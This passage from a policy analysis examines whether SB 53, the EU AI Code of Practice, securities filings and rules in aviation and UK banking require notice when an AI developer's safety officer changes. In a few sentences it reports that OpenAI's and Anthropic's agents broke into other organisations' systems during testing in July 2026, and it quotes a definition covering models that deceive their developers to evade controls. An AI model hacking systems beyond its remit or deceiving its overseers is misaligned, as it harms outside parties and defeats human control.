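Whether abolishing an office counts as modifying the framework is harder to settle. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. A lawyer for the state could argue that abolishing an office changes the company's organisational protocols, and so modifies its framework, before anyone edits the document. The company could reply that the definition covers only documented protocols, so the framework isn't modified until the document changes. The company's reading fits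 the wording better, but it would let a developer delay disclosure by delaying the edit. If the framework gives the abolished office a job, such as approving releases, the company could safely delay only until its next model release, when it would stop complying with its own framework.

The act doesn't define "material modification", although it defines 12 other terms. A modification might be material if it affects how well the developer controls risk, if it would change a reasonable reader's view of the developer, or just if it goes beyond fixing typos. The developer first decides whether a change is material, and the Attorney General could challenge that decision in court. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it doesn't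 have to recommend a definition of "material modification".

If a framework did name the officer, the developer would have to correct the name at some point after the officer left, because the act requires it to publish the framework that actually applies. But the correction would be hard to call material if the officer's duties and powers stayed the same, so the company could make it without giving a justification or meeting a deadline. The change might be material if the head of product replaced an independent officer, since a reader could reasonably think that the check on releases had become weaker. No court is known to have ruled on these questions.

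### Could an outdated description be misleading?

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

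SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about managing risk isn't limited to the framework, so it also covers blog posts, system cards and remarks by spokespeople. It probably covers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy too, even if that policy isn't the company's framework under the act.

A framework published in May might say "our Head of Preparedness reviews every major release". If the holder leaves in July and nobody takes over, the line is no longer true. But the company wrote it in good faith when it was true, and the exception refers to when the statement "was made". The state would have to argue that a company makes the statement again every day it leaves the page online, and the text doesn't settle whether it does.

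A new statement would be much riskier. If the company released a model in September, while the post was vacant, and wrote in the transparency report that the Head of Preparedness had reviewed the model, the good-faith exception would offer little protection. The statement would also probably be material, because readers would believe that a safety check had taken place when it hadn't. The company could avoid the problem by leaving the sentence out, since the ban covers false or misleading statements and a developer that says nothing about a vacant post will usually have made neither.

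The ban may still help people who ask direct questions. When a spokesperson tells a reporter that a post is filled, that is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The company therefore has a legal reason to make sure the answer is right, though it can also decline to answer.

### Reports to the state and protection for staff

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. The summaries don't have to say who is in charge. If one did mention a vacancy, the public would not find out, because the summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

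Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, certain cases of model weights being stolen or changed, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Losing a head of safety doesn't meet this definition.

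Employees have a better chance of raising such a change. The act protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably covers most people in safety roles. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a suspected violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them if they do.

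A member of Anthropic's safety staff could use this protection if the company's compliance framework required the RSO to approve releases and the company had continued making them while the post was empty. The protection wouldn't cover an employee who only thought the public should know about a new RSO, because an ordinary replacement doesn't violate the act or endanger anyone. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual report on what employees have disclosed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

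Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. Directors and officers see the reports at least quarterly, except those that accuse them personally. A board might therefore learn that a safety post had been empty for months while the public still didn't know.

### Redactions and penalties

A developer that publishes a document under the act may black out parts of it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The list doesn't include personal privacy, whereas Anthropic's policy allows the company to redact its Risk Reports for that reason. A developer that had named an officer in its framework would therefore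 need another ground to black out the name, such as a privacy statute, so it would be easier to leave the name out from the start.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. It applies only to large developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Steptoe, another law firm, lists failing to publish or update the framework among its examples of possible violations. In August 2026 The Next Web put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion, or about $1 million every 13 minutes, so the publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt the company more than the penalty.

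The table applies these clauses to the three kinds of change. Its entries are inferences from the text and not court rulings.

| Change | If the framework names only the office | If the framework also names the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | No notice | The developer must correct the name, but the 30-day rule applies only if a new name is material, which is doubtful |
| Vacancy | No notice, but a release without an approval that the framework requires would be a violation | The same, and the developer must remove the old name |
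| Abolition | If the office had significant duties, a modified framework and a justification within 30 days of the modification | The same |

### OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2026

The reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team shows how little these duties can require. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. But suppose the Financial Times was right, and that OpenAI also abolished the post of Head of Preparedness when Dylan Scandinaro moved to other work at the end of July.

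The framework that OpenAI had published two months earlier mentioned the post only in its list of seven people or groups who may propose updates. Deleting the title from that list would be hard to call a material modification, so the 30-day rule probably wouldn't have applied. The rule also didn't require OpenAI to make that edit.

OpenAI's framework doesn't promise that the company will have a Head of Preparedness, so OpenAI would not have broken a promise by lacking one. The framework lists who "may" propose updates, and a company can follow that rule even if one of the listed posts no longer exists. An outdated entry might mislead a reader about whether the post existed, but the state would struggle to show that this was material to managing catastrophic risk.

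The state's best argument would rest on OpenAI's more general commitment to keep the framework "up to date with OpenAI's policies and procedures" on SB 53 and the EU code. Leaving an abolished post in the list would arguably break that commitment, and a developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the act. But OpenAI set no deadline for updates, and it could reasonably say that it would correct the list during its first annual assessment of the framework, due around the start of 2027.

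The framework also refers readers to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. If that reference makes the appendix part of the legal framework, a change to the appendix could count as a material modification. This would have made no difference in July, because the appendix gives the Head of Preparedness no role. But OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If the new version took powers away from the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI might have to publish a justification within 30 days.

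So the July change probably didn't trigger any duty to notify the public, and SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to say which senior staff now do the team's work.

OpenAI isn't known to have revised the framework since. ConductAtlas found only changed links on the framework's web page between 27 August and 2 September, and its record of 10 September describes only formatting changes. Neither check covers the framework's PDF.

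A stronger framework would have led to more disclosure, though not sooner. If OpenAI's framework had required the Head of Preparedness to approve every assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities, abolishing the post would have required a substantive change to the text. If OpenAI had made that change on 31 July, it would have had until 30 August to publish it, about two weeks after the Financial Times broke the story. The public would have gained an official account of events and a justification, both of which are still missing.

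### Has California enforced the act?

No company is known to have been penalized under SB 53. The first prominent allegation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the case could become the first test of the law and expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It is unclear whether the Attorney General has taken action.

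The allegation concerned a model release, not a staff change, but it shows how outsiders can use the act. Although they can't sue the developer themselves, they can compare what it promised with what it did and take any discrepancy to the press or the state. They could do the same with a safety post if the developer's framework required the post and they had some way to find out that it was empty.

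California has obtained a public appointment from OpenAI without relying on SB 53. In October 2025, the company signed an agreement with the state's Attorney General so that it could restructure. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's conduct since then, the agreement gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to add a director who doesn't also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the founding trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, in September 2026, several weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum. But the agreement worked well for disclosure because it specified a seat and a deadline, which SB 53 doesn't do for safety posts, so anyone could see whether OpenAI had filled the seat in time.

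The legislature could amend SB 53 to require notice of such changes. In *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Chen (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted the act "amended to expand safeguards". It is unclear whether the company's proposal covers safety posts or whether legislators have taken it up. Cities probably couldn't require notice themselves, including San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and a rule requiring notice of a new safety officer would very likely count as one.

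### New York, Illinois and the remaining proposals

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have to register earlier. Registration could require notice of a change, which SB 53 doesn't, because states usually ask the companies they register for a contact. It is unclear whether developers must name the people responsible for safety, and how soon they must report a change. The contact might well be a compliance lawyer, whose name wouldn't show who approves releases. If New York doesn't publish the entries, the regulator could learn of a change of officer within days without the public ever finding out.

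Illinois' SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor checking whether a developer follows its framework would have to find out who carries it out, and would probably notice if an important post was empty. It is unclear whether the law requires the auditor to report this. If audits are annual, an officer who resigns just after one ends could be gone for almost a year before the next auditor asks about the post.

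OpenAI calls these two laws and SB 53 "harmonized approaches" and wants the federal government to build a national framework on them. If the laws are as similar as that suggests, New York and Illinois may have the same gap as California. A federal law that copied SB 53's governance clause would extend the gap to the whole country, and if it also overrode state laws, states could not close it.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have set up a register of AI auditors. Neither plan depended on a developer naming its own safety staff, though later amendments may have changed that. The public could use the register to learn who inspects a developer, but not who inside the company can stop a release.

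The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and it is unclear whether it asks signatories to name the officers responsible for safety. If it does, a signatory could comply by publishing the names once, unless the accord also asks for notice of changes.

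## Would the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI require notice of a change?

The EU's Code of Practice doesn't require a company to announce that someone in a safety role has left. If a company abolished a safety post, it would probably have to tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The public might hear later and in less detail, or not at all. A company could make an ordinary replacement without the AI Office or the public finding out.

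### What the code is and who signed it

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include large-scale cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, and people losing control of a model. The code, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. It is voluntary, but the European Commission has confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty.

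The code's safety and security chapter, one of three, covers who is responsible for risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Breaking the code isn't automatically illegal either, because the fines are for infringing the Act or defying the Commission's formal requests (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). A signatory that missed one of the code's deadlines would weaken its evidence of compliance, but the Commission would still have to find a breach of the law itself. California's SB 53, by contrast, makes a developer's own framework binding.

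The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Some of the smaller companies on the list may not have signed that chapter, because the Commission's *General FAQ* says it is optional for companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk.

An encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes Meta as the most notable company to have declined to sign the code as of January 2026, and lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as other companies that had not signed. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign, but they must demonstrate compliance "through other means". Meta would presumably have to explain to the AI Office who manages its systemic risks, but it has not accepted the code's specific deadlines for reporting changes.

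### Does the code assign responsibility to people, posts or committees?

The code doesn't require companies to give the names of the people who hold safety roles. Commitment 8 of its safety chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts, and Measure 8.1 describes an arrangement that is presumed adequate. Companies can choose another arrangement that suits their structure, and small companies get simpler versions.

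| Responsibility | What it involves | Who has it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, or an independent council or board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Senior executives who run activities such as research or products, with managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking that work, including risk assessments | At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run research or products |
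| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the system is adequate | A party such as a chief audit executive or a sub-committee |

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory's framework must describe how it allocates these responsibilities. A list of job titles and committees would meet this requirement, so replacing the person in a role wouldn't require an edit to the framework.

The condition on support and monitoring does depend on who holds the role, though. A title such as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) doesn't show whether an executive also runs research. When Anthropic last announced an RSO, in 2024, it chose its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Since July 2026, OpenAI's safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Neither Kaplan nor Glaese is known to hold the code's monitoring role. But to check the condition, the AI Office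 needs to know who holds that role and what else they do.

Measure 8.1 also calls for assigning responsibilities at several levels of the organisation, from the board to operational teams. OpenAI's public framework is vaguer, because it assigns them to corporate entities and leaves the detail to an older appendix. OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version.

### When would the AI Office hear of a change?

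Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, and of each update within five business days after the update is "confirmed". The code defines "confirmed" as having received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. So the five days start when the company approves a new text, not when somebody leaves.

Every update also needs a version number, a date and a change log explaining how and why the framework changed. A company that removed an abolished post from its framework would therefore have to tell the AI Office why.

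The code sets no fixed deadline for rewriting the framework. Measure 1.3 requires a company to update it "as appropriate" to keep its contents current. The measure also requires the company to assess the framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its own compliance with it, has been "materially undermined". If the assessment shows that an update is necessary, the company must make it without undue delay.

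A vacancy could trigger an early assessment. If a framework requires an RSO to approve releases and the post is empty, the assessment would have to record any release made without approval and why. If there was a risk of further failures, the company would also have to plan a remedy. But Measure 1.4 requires companies to send the AI Office the framework and its updates, and doesn't mention assessments. If the company filled the post two months later without changing the framework, it would have no update to send.

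The AI Office could still ask. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of the "key decisions" in their assessment and mitigation of systemic risk so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. The glossary counts "governance mitigations", including the allocation of responsibility under Commitment 8, as a kind of risk mitigation. Appointing the executive who monitors risk is therefore arguably one of those key decisions. (Anthropic's own policy leaves it much less clear whether a change of officer affects a risk mitigation.)

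### Could a Model Report reveal it?

Signatories must also give the AI Office a Model Report for each model, normally by the time they put it on the market. The report must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and describe how the company decided to proceed. For its most capable models, a company must send an updated report at least every six months unless, for example, the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed.

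A safety post is most likely to appear in the description of the decision. If the first report listed the chief executive and the Head of Safety Systems as having approved the release, and the next listed only the chief executive, an attentive official might ask why the second approval was missing. The company would also have to explain the edit in the report's change log. But if a new person took over the same post, both reports could use the same wording.

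A company must update the report earlier if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. A vacant safety post would require an update only if that case depended on the work of the person who held it, such as supervising the monitoring meant to catch misuse. The company must complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office access within five business days of approving it. The code allows the company to delay access by up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report.

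The AI Office could also learn of a vacancy through an incident report. Reports on serious incidents must include a root cause analysis that covers any failures of risk mitigations. The code counts governance among those mitigations, so a company whose model caused serious harm while nobody was running the relevant safety team might have to disclose the vacancy. The initial report doesn't have to include the analysis, and the company can submit the final report up to 60 days after resolving the incident.

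### OpenAI's list of people who may propose updates

The reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team shows how much the date of approval matters. OpenAI denies the break-up, but suppose it abolished the post of Head of Preparedness on Friday 31 July 2026.

The code requires a company to describe in its framework how it updates the framework, and to keep that description current. OpenAI would therefore have had to remove the title from its list at some point. This duty is firmer than any in SB 53, under which the outdated title probably didn't matter.

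If OpenAI had approved the corrected text the same day, the AI Office would have had it by Friday 7 August, before the Financial Times published its story in mid-August. The change log would have included OpenAI's reason. But if OpenAI had left the correction until its next annual assessment, the AI Office could have read about the change in the newspaper months before receiving the new text. It is unclear whether OpenAI sent any update.

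### What the public gets

Public disclosure falls under Measure 10.2, which is much weaker. Signatories publish summarised versions of their framework and Model Reports, and of updates to them, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The measure sets no deadline, and signatories may remove material to protect sensitive commercial information or to avoid weakening their safety and security measures.

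The code requires the summary of a Model Report to describe at least the results of the risk assessment and the safety and security measures in general terms, but it sets no such minimum for the summary of a framework. A company could probably omit how it allocates responsibility from the framework summary, arguing that readers don't need this to assess the risks. The summary would then stay the same even if the company abolished a post and sent the AI Office a full explanation.

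The table shows how these rules apply to the three kinds of change, assuming the framework names posts but not their holders. Its entries are inferences from the code's text.

| Change | Would the AI Office learn of it? | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Not automatically, though it could ask | No |
| Vacancy | Only if the company changes its framework, has to explain the vacancy in a report, or answers a question about it | Probably not |
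| Abolition | Yes, if the framework gives the post a role, within five business days of the company approving the new text | Only if the published summary mentions the post, and with no deadline |

Samwald and colleagues give two reasons for this confidentiality: companies keep the commercial secrecy that EU law already protects, and publishing some details could help people defeat the safeguards. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) similarly bars the European Commission from disclosing material it collects while investigating "in so far as" it contains business secrets or other confidential information.

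These are good reasons to withhold the design of a filter that blocks questions about weapons, but much weaker reasons to withhold the name of the person in charge of it. Anthropic announced Kaplan's appointment and Sam Altman announced Dylan Scandinaro's, so neither company seems to have considered those names trade secrets. A company might have a better case for delaying disclosure if a vacancy exposed a gap in its security, or if an employee had left for medical reasons, but neither would justify permanently hiding who holds the post.

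Private notice is still useful because the AI Office, unlike the public, can question a company or demand changes when it learns that a safety post is empty. Regulators in aviation and finance also receive notice of changes in some posts. But if only the AI Office has the information, outsiders can't tell whether the company reported the change correctly or whether officials acted on it.

Companies must report serious incidents, but the Commission has still relied partly on journalists to learn of them. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Commission officials said both companies had told them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission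 still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission would probably rely on journalists even more for staff changes, which companies mostly don't have to report.

### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only deal with companies informally before then. The Commission can now require information, evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that its first choice is to hold technical conversations with companies,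 as it has done since 2025. Officials in regular contact with a safety team would probably notice if someone new took charge of it, but the public wouldn't learn of the change from them.

*Article 91* of the AI Act gives the European Commission its most useful power for learning who holds a post. The Commission can request a company's compliance documents or "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, and the company must supply them. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power covers the companies that signed the code and also Meta, which did not sign.

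The Commission could write to each provider and ask who is responsible for systemic risk, since when, and what other duties they have. It would have to show that it needed the answers to assess compliance. That should be easy to show for a signatory that relies on the code's model arrangement, because one of the arrangement's conditions concerns the executive's other duties. It might be harder where the Act's scope is in dispute. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies to the summer's hacking incidents.

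### Has it asked about safety staff?

No public account shows the Commission asking who holds a safety post. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Virkkunen posted about her enforcement plans on LinkedIn the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the error.

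Article 91 requires model providers to answer the requests, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer "simple" requests when these concern AI systems, such as a chatbot built on a model.

More than 30 companies received requests. The questions covered copyright, training data, security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models already on the market. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act, which the safety chapter is meant to satisfy. Those questions might well cover who is responsible for risk, but the published accounts don't give their wording.

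The Commission didn't name the recipients of its questions at first. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission also declined to give details of its discussions with companies about the incidents. If a regulator keeps even the recipients' names confidential, the public can't expect to learn much about their answers.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Virkkunen said the questions covered the number of incidents, the kind that had occurred in Europe, the models that had caused them, and how the companies had corrected their practices. In answering the last question, a company could disclose a change of leadership if it had put someone new in charge of testing after an incident. OpenAI might also mention its July reorganisation,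 though it announced that to staff before discovering its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The AI Office should have enough staff to ask more directly. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of the office's employees work on AI safety. They have plenty of other work, but one of them could keep a list of the responsible executives at the largest providers and ask for corrections every few months.

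An employee who knew that a required safety post had been empty for two months could also tell the AI Office without waiting for a formal request. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, and the code treats not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities as one sign of a healthy company.

The AI Office also chairs a task force of signatories, set up to make sure companies apply the code consistently. The office could propose to the task force that companies treat a change of responsible executive as an update to the framework, so that each replacement or vacancy would start the five-day period. For the public to benefit too, companies would have to name the new executive, or state that the post was vacant, in their published summaries.

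## What notice do securities rules and other safety-critical industries require?

Securities law requires prompt public notice when certain senior people leave a company, and the deadline runs from the change itself, not from an edit to a document. A company listed in the United States must report these departures on Form 8-K, a short public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Audit Analytics' *CEO and CFO Departures*, the company must file within four business days and give the officer's name, the effective date and any material contract. Filings vary greatly in how much further detail they give. The rule applies to a short list of people, which probably wouldn't include a head of AI safety.

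### Which officers does Form 8-K cover?

Item 5.02 of the form covers directors and five officer posts: principal executive officer, president, principal financial officer, principal accounting officer and principal operating officer. Someone who does one of these jobs under another title also counts. For departures, the item also covers the company's "named executive officers", who are the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the three other best-paid executive officers, and up to two people who would have qualified but left during the year.

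A safety leader could get onto the list only as one of the three best-paid executive officers. The SEC defines an executive officer as the president, a vice president in charge of a principal business unit, division or function, or someone else who makes policy for the company. A researcher who earns $50 million a year and can block models but doesn't make company policy is not an executive officer.

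The category also updates with a delay. Posner explains in *Reminder* that a company determines who counts from its most recent filing that had to disclose executive pay. If a listed developer hired a chief safety officer in June and she left the following January, before its next annual pay disclosure, the developer might not have to give notice of her departure.

The securities rules cover fewer appointments than departures. A company must report new directors and new holders of the five posts, but not other new executives. It can delay the filing on a new officer until it announces the appointment publicly, according to the SEC staff guidance that PwC reproduces. The company must report a departure and its date, but not the reason, unless a director resigns over a disagreement with the company or is removed for cause.

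Form 8-K has an optional item for other events that a company considers important, which a developer could already use to announce a new head of safety. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) sets out special timing for this item when a company uses it to avoid telling some investors before others.

If OpenAI had been a listed company since 2024, Item 5.02 would have covered few or none of the twelve changes in its safety leadership described earlier. The most likely exception is the departure of Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the Superalignment team but was also chief scientist. The rule would have covered Fidji Simo's medical leave only if her job counted as one of the five posts. SEC staff have long said that when a finance chief temporarily hands over the job, the company must report that the person has stepped down, so the duty to report applies even to temporary leave.

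### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

These three companies have been listed for years, and the rule reaches people above their safety staff.

Item 5.02 covers the listed company's own principal operating officer. Lila Ibrahim, who co-chaired Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council in 2025, was chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, not of its listed parent, Alphabet. Alphabet would have to report her departure only if it treated her as an executive officer of the whole group and she was among its best paid. The same conditions apply to Shane Legg, who led the AGI Safety Council.

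At Microsoft, the rule covers Brad Smith because he is the company's president. In 2025 he oversaw the legal and policy department, which included the Office of Responsible AI, but the rule doesn't cover the person running that office. Meta has told the Future of Life Institute that it has a Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer might qualify as an executive officer, but "director" here means a middle-ranking manager, not a board member.

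### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI isn't known to have listed. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes OpenAI's June statement that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus and that "it may be a while". In August, Axios still described a listing as expected. Submitting a confidential draft doesn't create a duty to file Form 8-K.

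So two of the three developers now have to report changes among their top executives. For Anthropic, that includes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Jared Kaplan, the last person it announced as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), might count as a named executive officer. But the test under Item 5.02 is whether an officer has left the position that puts them on the list. If Kaplan handed the RSO job to a colleague and stayed on as chief science officer, he would still hold that position, and Anthropic would have nothing to report.

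The prospectus does give outsiders new information about insiders' shareholdings. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Kaplan as chief science officer and reports that he would keep about 239 million shares after the offering, including options and stock units. At the offer price of $83, they would be worth roughly $20 billion. If he is still the RSO, one of the two people who approve Anthropic's Risk Reports has a very large financial interest in the company's releases. Investors can see this only because he is a co-founder. An RSO hired from outside, with a smaller but still life-changing holding, might not appear in the table of insiders' holdings.

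Changes on the board are easier to track. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a copy of a Reuters report on the prospectus, lists the members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both are directors, so if either left the board, Anthropic would have to report it within four business days. It wouldn't necessarily have to report a departure from the committee alone.

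Changes of trustees at the Long-Term Benefit Trust probably fall outside Item 5.02, because trustees are neither directors nor officers of Anthropic. But the trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors and, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), can generally remove them.

According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the prospectus also warns investors that the company may fail to keep key staff, and its risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei's reputation is also among them. It is unclear whether the prospectus names the RSO or treats the loss of safety staff as a separate risk.

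A general warning that key people might leave doesn't identify who has left, so it is a poor substitute for notice. It can also become misleading. In a 2021 case about a privacy flaw at Google, a US appeals court held that a company may mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A shareholder could try the same argument against a developer that warned it might lose its safety leaders when it had already lost them. The shareholder would have to show that the loss mattered to investors, which would be hard for most safety posts.

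Another securities rule comes closer to what is needed. Since 2023, it has required listed companies to state in their annual reports which management positions or committees are responsible for cybersecurity risk, and to describe the relevant expertise of the people in them, though companies don't have to name those people. An equivalent rule for catastrophic risk from AI would show each year whether the responsible post still existed, but the post could be empty for months between reports without the company having to disclose it.

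### Three rules that name a safety or compliance post

US airlines have the closest equivalent to a head of AI safety. Section 119.65 of the federal aviation regulations requires each airline operating large passenger aircraft to have qualified people in five positions "or equivalent", including Director of Safety. The airline must list the holders' names in its manual and tell its local office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 10 days of "any change in personnel or any vacancy" in those positions.

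This clause covers both replacements and vacancies. The airline can't avoid it by leaving a name out of a document, since the regulation requires the name. To abolish the post, the airline needs the FAA to approve a different set of positions and must show that it can operate just as safely with them. As the rule is worded, an airline without a Director of Safety is out of compliance from the first day, but the rule doesn't limit how long the vacancy may last.

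It doesn't tell passengers anything, however. Neither the airline nor the FAA has to publish the name or the notice.

Britain's rules for financial firms do give the public a record. Under the Senior Managers regime, which rests on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a bank needs a regulator's approval before somebody takes up a senior management function. These functions include chief risk officer, head of compliance oversight and money laundering reporting officer. The regulator therefore hears of an appointment before it happens. When a senior manager leaves the role, the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has required the firm to file a form within seven business days. (The FCA consulted in 2025 on loosening parts of the regime, so some of the time limits may have changed.)

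The act also requires the FCA to keep a public record of the people it has approved, called the Financial Services Register. Anyone can search it online for free and see a person's current and past functions, the firm and the dates. A reader can therefore easily check whether a bank's compliance head has changed, but there is no similar page for Anthropic's RSO.

A colleague can cover for an absent senior manager at a bank without approval for less than 12 weeks in a year, if the absence is temporary or the bank couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as Head of Preparedness in late March 2025. Under a similar rule, unapproved cover would have had to end by about mid-June, six months before OpenAI advertised the job.

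The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is the least demanding of the three. Some organisations, including those that monitor people on a large scale, must appoint a data protection officer. Under Article 37(7), they must publish the officer's contact details and send them to the data protection authority. European regulators have interpreted this to mean that the authority should get the officer's name, but the public can be given a generic address, such as a mailbox. A company that changed officers but kept the same mailbox would therefore have nothing new to publish. The article sets no deadline and doesn't mention vacancies.

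| Rule | Post | Deadline | Recipient | Public access | Vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 5.02 | Directors, five top posts, named executive officers | Four business days; the company can delay notice of a new officer until it announces the appointment | SEC | Yes, with names | The departure must be reported, but the company need not say how it will fill the post |
| US airlines, section 119.65 | Director of Safety and four others | 10 days | FAA | No | Must be reported within the same 10 days |
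| UK Senior Managers regime | Chief risk officer, head of compliance and others | Approval before starting; seven business days after leaving | FCA, or the Prudential Regulation Authority for some functions | Yes, with names, functions and dates | The register shows that the last holder has gone; short cover needs no approval |
| GDPR, Article 37 | Data protection officer | None | Data protection authority | Contact details, but not necessarily the name | Not mentioned, though an organisation that must have an officer breaks the rule by lacking one |

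In all three sectors, regulators decided which posts a firm must have and then asked who held them. AI lacks this advantage because developers choose their own posts, and OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen quite different ones.

### What a rule for AI developers would have to settle

No known published proposal would require public notice when an AI safety post changes hands. The nearest is probably California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for complying with their safety protocols, but not to announce when those staff changed.

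A drafter would first have to define who is covered, and would do better to describe functions, as the British rules do. A list of titles wouldn't work, because OpenAI alone has used three titles for what is probably one job. The rule might cover anyone whose approval the framework requires before a release, the chair of any group that reviews the evidence, and whoever leads the testing for dangerous capabilities, which is perhaps three to six people at each developer.

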